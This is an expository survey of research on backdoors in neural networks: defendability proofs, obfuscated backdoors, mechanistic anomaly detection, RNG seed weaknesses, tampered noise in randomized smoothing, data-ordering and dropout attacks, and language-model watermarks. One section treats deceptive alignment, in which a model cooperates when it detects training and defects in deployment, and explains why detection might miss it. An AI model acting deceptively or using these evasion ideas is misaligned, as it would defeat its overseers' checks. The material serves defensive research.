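A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class gives those labels. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, functions that output 1 only on a single interval of the number line can shatter two points but not three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. For unions of two intervals, it is 4. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the paper, describes the VC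 dimension of neural networks as similar to their number of parameters.

Let $d$ be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and that no defender can guarantee more than $1-\frac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these values are above 1/2. Such a defender can therefore almost always win if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

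The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of $d$ points. The attacker gives $d-1$ of the points probability $\varepsilon$ each and the last point the remaining probability. The original function labels the $d-1$ points at random. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker flips its label, which is possible because the class shatters the set. The labels are still random after the flip, so for these points the defender can only guess.

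### Retraining and voting

The defence learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs and checks whether the two agree on the given input. Suppose credit scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally common, and a bank's model approves a loan exactly when the applicant's score is at least 600. The random trigger is 237, so the attacker alters the model to approve that score too. Here $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, and the scores that the altered model approves form a union of two intervals.

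The defender receives the altered model and the score 237. They draw 200 random scores, label them with the model and find the rule with the fewest intervals that fits those labels. With probability 82%, none of the 200 scores is 237. Every sampled score below 600 then has the label "refuse", so the new rule refuses 237 and contradicts the model. If the sample includes 237, the new rule copies the backdoor.

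The defender repeats this 25 times with fresh samples and rejects if most of the new rules contradict the model. The backdoor goes undetected only if at least 13 of the 25 samples include 237, which has a probability of about one in 7,500. If the model has no backdoor, the new rules can be wrong only about scores close to 600, so false alarms are rare. The vote could miss a trigger of 599, since the new rules are unreliable so close to the boundary, but a random trigger is unlikely to fall there.

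The general proof involves the same trade-off. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs contains no altered inputs with probability at least 4/5. From that many examples, a learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the output for a new input with an error of at most about $5d\varepsilon$. Voting can make the risk from contaminated samples as small as desired, and the learner's errors account for the remaining $15d\varepsilon$.

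In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add a defence that does not relearn anything. Write $|h-g|$ for the fraction of inputs on which $h$ and $g$ differ. The defender receives a function $f'$ and draws a function $h$ with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-|h-f'|/\varepsilon},$$

where $P$ is a prior distribution over the class. The defender rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the given input. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes each distance by at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore changes the probability of each $h$ by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the original $f$ is the centre, $h$ usually agrees with $f$ at $x^*$, because $x^*$ is random and played no part in the choice of $f$. So $h$ will usually agree with $f$ at $x^*$ when $f^*$ is the centre as well, and the defender notices that $f^*$ does not.

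With a suitable prior, the failure probability is of order $d\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{d\varepsilon}$, slightly worse than for voting. Christiano and colleagues still consider this approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate it by adding Gaussian noise to the network's weights.

### Learnable behaviour is defendable

The Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth method takes exponential time. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability, whatever the distribution of inputs. Replacing the method with such an algorithm makes the voting defence efficient, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The defender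 needs no examples of triggers, unlike a defender who wants to reconstruct a poisoned trigger condition from labels.

The argument holds however the attacker writes $f^*$, even if $f^*$ is outside the class, because the defender only runs the suspect function on random inputs and nearly all its answers agree with $f$. So if an efficient algorithm can learn the model's behaviour without the backdoor, obfuscating the backdoored version doesn't protect the attacker in this game.

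For 99% confidence, however, the proof requires 922 separately trained copies. The game also presents a trigger half the time, whereas a deployed model might receive one only once in a million inputs. A method with a 1% false-alarm rate would then raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

The converse does not hold in general, since some classes are defendable but not learnable. Christiano and colleagues establish or discuss these cases, where "small" means polynomial size:

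| Function class | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that query a shared random function | No | Yes |
| Small decision trees, uniform inputs | Unknown from random examples alone | Yes, in about the time of one evaluation |
| Small Boolean formulas | No, if certain cube roots in modular arithmetic are hard to compute | Open |
| Small circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

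### A random function can leave no room for a backdoor

To separate defence from learning, Christiano and colleagues use the *random oracle* model, in which every program can query the same truly random function $R$. Their class contains one function $f_K(x)=R(K\,\|\,x)$ for each $n$-bit key $K$, where $\|$ joins two strings. Slightly more than $n$ answers usually determine the key, but finding it requires querying $R$ for one candidate key after another, so no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class.

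The random function also makes any two members of the class disagree on many inputs. For $n=20$ the class has about a million functions, and even the closest pair will probably disagree on more than 49% of uniformly random inputs. An attacker who must choose $f^*$ from the class therefore has no valid choice, and the defender wins by always accepting.

This result doesn't mean much, so Christiano and colleagues enlarge the class. Each function may now have one special input with its own output, stored openly in the function's description. The attacker can always insert a backdoor this way, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the special one. The enlarged class is still not learnable.

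Replacing $R$ with a pseudorandom function would give an example that ordinary programs can run. But pseudorandomness concerns a single random key, and it doesn't rule out two keys whose functions differ on only a few inputs, which the attacker could exploit. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a suitable example exists if one-way functions do, but they have not proved it.

### A punctured key hides a change at one input

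For small circuits, the pseudorandom function helps the attacker instead. The proof uses a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. The key's owner can turn the key into a punctured key that computes every value except the one at $x^*$. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the value at $x^*$ looks random.

The tree construction from "Networks that compute pseudorandom functions" has this property. To puncture the key $s$ at the input 010, the owner releases three values from the tree: $G_1(s)$, which covers all inputs that start with 1; $G_0(G_0(s))$, which covers those that start with 00; and $G_1(G_1(G_0(s)))$, which covers 011. Anyone with these values can compute every output except the one at 010.

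The original function in the proof is an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function $F_K$. The obfuscation is of the kind described in "Backdoors locked with a secret key", which makes circuits of equal size that compute the same function indistinguishable. The argument compares this circuit with two others:

- The intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and stores the correct value $F_K(x^*)$ for the missing input. It computes the same function as the original, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
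- The backdoored circuit is identical except that it stores the opposite value at $x^*$. A defender who could distinguish it from the intermediate circuit could tell the correct value from the wrong one using only the punctured key, which would break the pseudorandom function.

The defender's chance of winning therefore exceeds 1/2 by only a negligible amount, even though the two functions differ at a single input out of $2^n$. Sufficiently deep networks can imitate any circuit gate by gate, so the same result holds for the class of all polynomial-size neural networks. ARC suggests that the obfuscation may be unnecessary if the punctured key also hides which input is missing.

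A defender with unlimited time would still win. The VC dimension is at most the number of bits needed to describe a function in the class. With million-bit descriptions and $n=128$, the voting defence would therefore fail in fewer than one game in $10^{31}$. A defender who had the original key $K$ could win quickly by computing $F_K$ on the given input and comparing the result with the output of the function they were given.

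The construction works only if the original function is itself pseudorandom. A loan classifier whose normal decisions are easy to relearn isn't pseudorandom. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can defend every network, but it may still be feasible to defend the networks people usually train.

### Decision trees, and a defence that reads the mechanism

A decision tree examines one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random inputs, a defender can protect small trees just by rejecting any input for which the tree examines too many different bits before reaching a leaf.

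For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $10^{-10}$. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf after testing 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches any given leaf of this kind with probability at most $2^{-17}$, so an honest tree's false-alarm rate is at most $1{,}000\cdot2^{-17}$, or about 0.8%.

For the backdoored tree, suppose $x^*$ reaches a leaf of depth $a$ in $f$ and one of depth $b$ in $f^*$. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. An input reaches both if it matches $x^*$ on the bits tested along the two paths. There are at most $a+b$ of these bits, so at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs match. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $a+b$ is at least 34. Since $x^*$ is random, $a$ is almost always at most 16, in which case $b$ is at least 18 and the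 defender rejects.

The depth check takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no other inputs, whereas learning algorithms usually need many examples. The defender could also use a known learning algorithm that queries the tree on chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a *mechanistic* defence because it relies on how the function computed its answer, as ARC's mechanistic estimates of averages do.

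A similar check for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT, might flag inputs that produce an unusual pattern at some gate. Thomas Read found an obstacle. Let $f$ be $x_{n-1}\wedge x_n$, and let $f^*$ compute

$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge\dots\wedge x_{n-1})\;\vee\;(x_{n-1}\wedge x_n).$$

The two differ only when the first $n-1$ bits are 1 and the last is 0. In this form, the first bracket is almost never 1, so the trigger stands out. But Read rewrote $f^*$ as an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each possible input pattern with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs. No gate then receives an unusual pattern when the trigger arrives. A defender might have to rewrite a formula before looking for anomalies in it.

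### Why the undetectability theorems do not conflict

In the 2022 definition by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the auditor receives only a model and must tell it from an honestly trained one. In this game, the defender also receives an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. Having the input helps a lot against the signature backdoor, because a defender with the weights can't find a trigger but can recognise one by running the model's own signature check on it.

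The triggers also differ, because in the game the trigger is always drawn from $\mathcal D$, whereas the 2022 attacker can choose how to make triggers, and they needn't resemble draws from $\mathcal D$. The VC theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining would catch the 2022 triggers, because new copies learn to agree with the honest model on ordinary inputs and may behave unpredictably on others.

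The statistically hidden backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa falls outside the game for a different reason. Honestly sampled projection layers also have keys that work equally well, so there is no separate original function whose output at the trigger a defender could recover.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead let the attacker choose the input but assume that the true labels come from nature and have a known structure. Their defender corrects the answer without deciding whether the input is a trigger (see "Guaranteeing honest randomness, and removing a backdoor without finding it"). Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attacks without backdoors. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some generative tasks, a defence that computes further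 after seeing the input is strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model.

### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues chose this game partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of being in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, ordinary training replaces the attacker, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

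The VC theorem gives some reason for optimism. ARC argues that if the two models differed on much more than a fraction $1/d$ of the training data, training would correct the bad behaviour. This assumes that the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the remaining cases $\varepsilon$ is small, and a defender with unlimited computation wins the game.

However, ARC doubts that the winning strategies would transfer to deceptive models. Retraining relies on the trigger being random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. A newly trained copy might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The game also draws every trigger from $\mathcal D$, but signs of deployment, such as news from after training ended, may never occur in $\mathcal D$.

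A mechanistic defence might transfer better if it could identify the model's computation for detecting that training has ended. Few such defences exist. The obfuscation theorem raises a related concern, because trained networks are hard to understand even without deliberate obfuscation.

ARC is somewhat hopeful because defence would be easy with the original key. Developers can keep the counterpart of that key, a record of how the model was produced. In a talk, Hilton (2024) suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. Nobody has yet proved that this would be enough. To study the question, ARC proposes new versions of the game, including one that gives the defender a trace of the attacker's computation and another that lets the attacker choose any trigger meeting a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

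### Between decision trees and arbitrary circuits

Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable a central challenge. Their candidate is small Boolean formulas, or equivalently circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. No later theorem appears to have settled this case or covered a realistic class of trained networks. Alam and Saalmann's *Backdoors in ML* (2026), notes from an MIT lecture, still lists as open the related question of what mathematical structure a defender needs to neutralise a backdoor.

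Practical work on this problem, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, aims to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal route. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) looks for anomalies while the model runs and does not assume that rare codewords or patterns cause them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether an output can be attributed to trusted data, so the detector doesn't have to interpret the model's internal activations. Both papers connect the problem to backdoors, which provide test cases with a known trigger. Success on such tests would show that a detector works against particular attacks, but defendability requires a method that beats every attacker who knows it.

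## Weak, tampered and secretly keyed random number generators

An attacker who can predict or alter a network's random numbers may not need an elaborate backdoor. In February 2026, Prabhu and colleagues surveyed 13 machine-learning libraries and found that several set their seeds in ways an attacker could exploit.

### Seeds in the main libraries

A good algorithm doesn't help if the seed is guessable, and the libraries differ a lot in how they choose theirs:

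| Library | Default seed | Secure generator available? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Operating system's random source, but system time on 32-bit Windows | Only through an add-on |
| TensorFlow | Operating system | No |
| JAX, JAX Privacy | None, the user must supply one | No |
| Keras | The fixed string "global_seed" | No |
| tf.keras | A number from 1 to a billion | No |
| NumPy, scikit-learn | Operating system | No |
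| Opacus | Operating system | Yes, but off by default |
| Diffprivlib | Operating system | Yes |
| TensorFlow Privacy | System time, for noise on combined updates | No |
| TensorFlow Federated | System time | No |
| FedML-AI | Operating system | No |

The last five libraries and JAX Privacy all add noise for differential privacy, which requires a secure generator, but only Opacus and Diffprivlib offer one. Opacus relies on an add-on last updated in 2021, which Prabhu and colleagues had to build by hand to use with current software. As far as they know, none of the 13 libraries tests its generator with a standard statistical test suite.

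They consider two threats. An attacker may exploit a fault that already exists, such as a guessable seed, or may compromise the supply chain by getting altered code into a library that other people download. Supply-chain attackers can do more damage because they can change the random numbers as well as predict them. (With enough control they could even plant a provably hidden backdoor, as in "Backdoors hidden in random weights".)

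### Why privacy noise has to be unpredictable

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output can change when one record changes. These probabilities come entirely from the noise. For an observer who knows the seed, the noise is a fixed number, so each dataset has only one possible output. If two datasets that differ in one record have different totals, some output has probability 1 for one dataset and 0 for the other, which violates the definition of differential privacy for every $\varepsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1.

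TensorFlow Federated shows how this could happen in practice. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model, and a server adds noise to their combined update before sending it back. The library seeds this noise from the server's clock and increases the seed by a fixed rule each round. According to Prabhu and colleagues, a participant who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds has only about $2^{23}$ seeds to try, at microsecond precision. The participant can generate the noise for each seed and subtract it from the published update. The right seed removes the noise, while a wrong one roughly doubles its variance. This difference would be easy to see because an update has so many entries.

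Ordinary batch shuffling has no such secret to protect, so an observer can't break a guarantee by knowing the order of the batches. The exception is private training, where the privacy calculation relies on the observer not knowing which records are in a batch. Suppose a training step has $\varepsilon=1$ for the records in its batch, and each record enters with probability 1%. For an observer who doesn't know the batch, the step's $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(1+0.01(e-1))$, or about 0.017. For an observer who can predict the selection, it is 1 for every record in the batch.

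*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends using a CSPRNG, never saving seeds, and giving parallel generators different seeds. It describes the Mersenne Twister as insecure for differential privacy. Two releases that use the same seed could contain identical noise, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it. According to *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024), the developers replaced the C library's generator in their software with the secure one in Windows. However, *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that tests and simulations without sensitive data usually need a known seed so that others can reproduce the results.

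Statistical privacy audits don't detect a predictable generator. Prabhu and colleagues ran the auditing tool DeltaSiege on Opacus ten times at each of six privacy settings. With protection against rounding errors switched on, the tool reported 36 violations with the secure generator and 32 with the insecure one. Similar counts are expected because the tool examines the distribution of the outputs, which is nearly the same for both generators.

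### Replacing random functions as a program runs

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that corrects these faults without requiring changes to each library's code. It analyses the library's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers. When the program starts, RNGGuard replaces the basic random functions in memory with its own versions. In static mode, the replacements use a seed from the operating system, or a CSPRNG if the numbers are for differential privacy. In dynamic mode, RNGGuard also tests the numbers in groups of 100 and warns the user if they don't fit the expected distribution.

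The time for one pass through CIFAR-10 with a small image classifier was:

| Training | Without RNGGuard | Static mode | Dynamic mode, all numbers tested | Dynamic mode, a tenth tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 s | 22 s | 132 s | not reported |
| Differentially private | 55 s | about 64 s | 571 s | 108 s |

Static mode is therefore fast enough for routine use, particularly in private training. Testing every number makes private training about ten times slower, although the paper reports an overhead of 650%. The 108 seconds in the last column also depends on running the tests alongside training instead of pausing training for each test.

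In one check, Prabhu and colleagues altered PyTorch's weight initialization function so that it returned uniform numbers instead of Gaussian ones. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the Gaussian distribution. But the test is designed to flag numbers from an untampered generator 1% of the time, so a long run will produce many false warnings, and 100 numbers are too few to reveal a small bias reliably.

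### Seeds recovered from generated images

A small set of possible seeds can also reveal information about a model's outputs. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can often recover the seed used to generate that noise from the finished image.

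Popular image-generation software has two faults in how it handles seeds. Some programs choose the seed from a small range, such as 0 to 100,000 in the reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Others accept a long seed but generate the noise on a CPU with PyTorch's Mersenne Twister, which uses only the seed's lowest 32 bits, so seeds that differ by a multiple of $2^{32}$ produce the same noise.

The attacker must know which model made the image. The attack converts the image back into the model's internal representation and compares it with the starting noise for every possible seed, using the mean squared difference. Unrelated noise gives an average difference of 2.00 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the lowest difference among $2^{32}$ wrong seeds should be only about six standard deviations below average, near 1.94. The right seed therefore stands out even if the image retains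 only a slight trace of its starting noise.

Mächtle and colleagues found the right seed among 100,000 possibilities for all 1,000 test images, in about 85 seconds each. They estimate that they could recover the seeds of about 95% of the images they studied on CivitAI, a sharing site, in 140 minutes. At that speed, searching $2^{64}$ seeds would take over a million years, so using all 64 bits of the seed would make this search infeasible.

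The seed is valuable mainly because it helps an attacker recover the prompt, and people sell prompts on online marketplaces. Methods that guess a prompt, generate an image and compare it with the target don't work well with the wrong seed. Changing the seed altered the image's internal representation about four times as much as changing one style term in the prompt. With the right seed, the recovered prompts produced images 8 to 11% closer to the originals than earlier methods did, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

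Mächtle and colleagues reported the faults to the developers. Hugging Face acknowledged the problem in its Diffusers library but planned no immediate change, and most of the other projects had not replied when the paper appeared.

The 32-bit limit should also affect privacy noise. FedML-AI draws its noise from PyTorch's default generator, so on a CPU there are at most $2^{32}$ possible noise sequences, even if the operating system's seed is unpredictable. An attacker might be able to search them all. Prabhu and colleagues also applied RNGGuard, which replaces the generator with a CSPRNG, to this library.

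### A certificate that depends on Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier's answer by running the classifier on noisy copies of the input, is vulnerable to noise with the wrong distribution, even if nobody can predict the noise. Let $p$ be the share of copies that receive the most common label when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. An adversary who shifts the input by a distance $r$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $r$.

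The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. The boundary then lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary gives a smaller one. With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. In practice, the software estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the 99.9% bound is 0.9993 and the radius is $3.2\sigma$.

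The wrong noise can make the certificate false. For example, suppose the input is a single number that lies 0.01 above the decision boundary, and $\sigma=0.25$. Gaussian noise leaves 51.6% of the copies above the boundary, and the formula gives the correct radius of 0.01. If an attacker makes all the noise positive, every copy stays above the boundary. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius then becomes 0.80, which is 80 times the correct value.

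Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested this kind of attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10. They altered NumPy's default generator so that the Gaussian noise became lopsided or had too many values near zero or too few. They then certified 500 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and compared the radii with honest ones. The last column shows how often the altered generator passed a standard test that counts ones and zeros:

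| Change to the noise | Largest inflation of a radius | Images inflated at least 1.5 times | Frequency tests passed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Slightly too many positive values | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Far too many values near zero | 41 times | 26% | 0 |
| Slightly too many values near zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 |
| Too few values near zero | 2 times | 4% | 0 |

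A moderate error can produce the factor of 81 when an image is close to the decision boundary, because its true radius is close to zero. At $\sigma=0.25$, raising $p$ from 0.505 to 0.845 is enough. The share of images whose radius is inflated by at least 1.5 times is a better measure of the practical risk than the factor of 81. In earlier tests on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 17% of images within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice that radius.

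An attacker may also want to make the radius too small. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier, so a user who gets a smaller radius than expected may waste a lot of computing power trying to increase it.

### Which tests noticed the altered noise

Dahiya and colleagues tested the altered generators with a suite of 15 tests published by NIST, the US standards agency. A good generator should pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs of each test. On strings of a million bits, all the altered generators failed the frequency test and two others. The attack escapes detection on much shorter strings, because the pass rates for the two mild versions did not clearly fall until the strings exceeded 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits.

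The size of the change explains this. The pass rates for the slightly lopsided noise fit a generator that makes about one in five negative values positive, which changes one bit in 640. This change removes about 1,560 ones from a million bits, three times the normal random variation of 500. In 100,000 bits, the loss and the random variation are both about 160. In 100 bits, the loss is far too small to notice.

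A test suited to the purpose would need much less data. If one negative value in five becomes positive, 60% of the noise is positive instead of 50%. Counting the signs of 1,000 values would reveal an excess of more than six standard deviations, and certifying a single CIFAR-10 image uses about 31 million values. RNGGuard's test of 100 values would flag roughly one group in ten, compared with one in a hundred for untampered noise, so the user would have to count the warnings to notice the tampering. No single test of normality caught every change. The Shapiro–Wilk test, applied to 5,000 values, easily detected the slightly lopsided noise but missed the version with slightly too many values near zero.

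The reduction in "Whether the generator or the seed changes what a model learns" leads to a more general check that uses certification to test the noise. A user can certify a sample of inputs twice, once with the generator being tested and once with a trusted CSPRNG, and compare the radii. This could miss an attacker who alters the noise only for a few chosen inputs.

One result for the unaltered generators looks like an error. The Mersenne Twister failed all 1,000 frequency tests but passed the linear-complexity test, even though linear complexity is its known weakness in other test batteries. Padding its 32-bit outputs with zeros to 64 bits would produce this pattern. Dahiya and colleagues also call NumPy's default generator cryptographically secure, which Prabhu and colleagues deny. Passing the suite doesn't prove that a generator is secure. In the suite's documentation, *A Statistical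 Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warn that statistical tests can't replace cryptanalysis.

Dahiya and colleagues ask NIST for standards that cover machine learning. They want official tests of the distributions that programs actually use, with samples of around 100,000 for Gaussian noise, and possibly a separate set of tests for attacks on a running system. They also point out that an attacker can alter the code that turns random bits into Gaussian numbers, even if the source of the bits is perfectly secure. NIST (2022) had already decided to revise its test suite. *Testing the tests*, which describes the revision as still in progress, found imprecise constants, incorrect worked examples and programming bugs in the current version.

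### Control of batch order and dropout

Supply-chain attackers can also interfere with training without changing the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the training examples can stop a model from learning or teach it behaviour they choose. When the order is random, the errors of successive gradient estimates tend to cancel, but an attacker can arrange the examples so that the errors add up.

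The most recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, moved 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images to the front, in an order designed to push the network's ReLU units towards outputting only zeros. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. It was 95.39% when they moved 20 images and 95.67% when they moved 50. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance. The experiment used a different method from the 2021 one, so it is not a direct replication, and nobody seems to have published one.

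Controlling the data was far more effective. When Li and colleagues added 200 artificial images, all with the same label, and let the victim shuffle everything, accuracy fell to about 86–88% for most choices of label.

An attacker who controls only the seed can't impose an order like this. There are about $2^{866{,}000}$ ways to order 60,000 images, but a 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ of them. Only about one order in $2^{1587}$ starts with a given list of 100 images, so almost certainly no seed produces even that start. The attacker would have to alter the shuffling code or the generator, or use the most harmful order they can find by trying different seeds.

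Dropout gives an attacker more control because it involves new random choices at every training step. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, assumed that the attacker decides which unit outputs to switch off but must switch off the usual number. Their results depended on the attacker's aim:

- Switching off the strongest outputs almost stopped learning. Accuracy fell to 10–12% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1% on CIFAR-100, about the same as guessing.
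- Hiding the examples of one class from the network made it miss nearly all of them later. It recognised at most 0.5% of that class.
- A subtler attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier left overall accuracy unchanged but reduced one class's precision from 81.7% to 47.1%. More than half the images that the network assigned to that class then belonged elsewhere.

Merely making dropout less random did little harm. Switching off the same half of every batch reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 79.4%.

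Yuan and colleagues argue that such attacks are deniable because untampered dropout might have switched off the same units, but for some attacks this is extremely unlikely. In a layer with 512 units and a dropout rate of one half, untampered dropout switches off every unit for a given example with probability $2^{-512}$. A record of which units were dropped would therefore be strong evidence of tampering, but they consider that keeping a full record would take too many resources. Measuring precision for each class, as well as overall accuracy, would reveal the subtler attack without such a record.

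### A secret key in the generator

Altered noise and biased dropout leave statistical traces, so a more careful attacker would want numbers that look random to everyone else. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency achieved something close to this with Dual EC, a generator that it persuaded NIST to include in a standard. A backdoor in Dual EC made later outputs predictable to whoever held the secret behind it. The generator appeared in a draft in 2004, and although researchers were questioning its security by 2005, the company RSA still made it the default in a widely used cryptography library. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed that the agency ran a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

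The same idea has a benign use in watermarking a language model's text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a sampler uses a random number to choose one. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir replace these random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function whose key only the model's owner has. By the same reduction, anyone who could tell watermarked text from ordinary text without the key, no matter how many times they queried the model, could also break the pseudorandom function.

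To see how the owner detects the mark, suppose the model writes its text as a string of bits, and $p$ is the probability that the next bit is 1. The sampler computes a number $u$ between 0 and 1 from the key and writes 1 if $u\le p$ and 0 otherwise. The owner later recomputes each $u$ and gives each bit the score

$$\ln\frac1u\ \text{ if the bit is 1},\qquad \ln\frac1{1-u}\ \text{ if the bit is 0}.$$

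For text written without the key, $u$ has nothing to do with the bit, so the average score is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. For marked text, small values of $u$ tend to go with 1s and large values with 0s. The average score is then

$$\int_0^p\ln\frac1u\,du+\int_p^1\ln\frac1{1-u}\,du=1+H(p),$$

where $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the choice. The owner doesn't need to know $p$ to compute the score. An even choice with $p=0.5$ raises the average score to 1.69, while a choice with $p=0.99$ raises it only to 1.06.

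### How much entropy the mark needs

Over $L$ bits, the mark raises the total score by the text's total entropy, while the score's standard deviation is about $\sqrt L$. In a text of 10,000 bits, the total for unmarked text is 10,000, give or take 100. If the model's choices have an average entropy of 0.1 per bit, the marked total is about 11,000, which is ten standard deviations higher. If the average is 0.01, the difference is only one standard deviation, and the owner can't reliably detect the mark.

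Christ, Gunn and Zamir's theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. It guarantees that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, that the detector almost never flags text written independently of the key, and that it almost always recognises an unedited response whose entropy is at least of order $\lambda\sqrt L$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. They measure a response's entropy by how improbable it was under the model.

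Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. If a model always answers a question with the same word, an undetectable mark can't change that word, so the marked answer is identical to the unmarked one.

The sampler must also avoid using the same numbers twice. If $u$ depended only on the key and the position in the text, the model would give the same answer every time someone repeated a question, and an observer would notice. The sampler therefore uses truly random numbers to generate the start of each response, until this opening has enough entropy to be practically unique. It then feeds the opening into the pseudorandom function along with the position. The text doesn't mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible endpoint.

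### What survives editing

This makes the mark fragile. Changing one word of the opening changes every later value of $u$ that the detector computes, and the mark disappears. Replacing a later word does less damage, but inserting one can misalign every position after it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir also give a version that restarts repeatedly throughout the text, so the owner can recognise any sufficiently long and unpredictable passage that remains intact. An editor can still remove the mark with small changes spread over the whole text.

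Christ and Gunn addressed this in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that the receiver can still recognise it after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded strings also look random to anyone without the key. The sampler uses such a string in place of its random bits, so the resulting text partly agrees with the string.

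In their main construction, the key is a list of small groups of positions whose bits always have an even sum in an encoded string. If a fraction $e$ of the bits have changed at random, a group of $t$ positions still has an even sum with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2e)^t}{2}.$$

With groups of four and a fifth of the bits changed, each sum has a 56.5% chance of being even, compared with 50% for unmarked text. Over 1,000 independent groups, the owner would expect 565 even sums instead of 500, a difference of about four standard deviations. Secure codes need larger groups, whose size grows with the logarithm of the string's length, and therefore need more groups.

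Christ and Gunn prove that the resulting mark survives random substitutions and deletions of a constant fraction of the text. The proof that it remains undetectable requires stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions, based on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations modulo 2. The text also needs a certain amount of entropy per word, not just a total of order $\lambda\sqrt L$. Where the model is almost certain of the next bit, the encoded string has little effect on which bit is chosen, and this acts like an error. An editor can still remove the mark by having another model rewrite the text from scratch.

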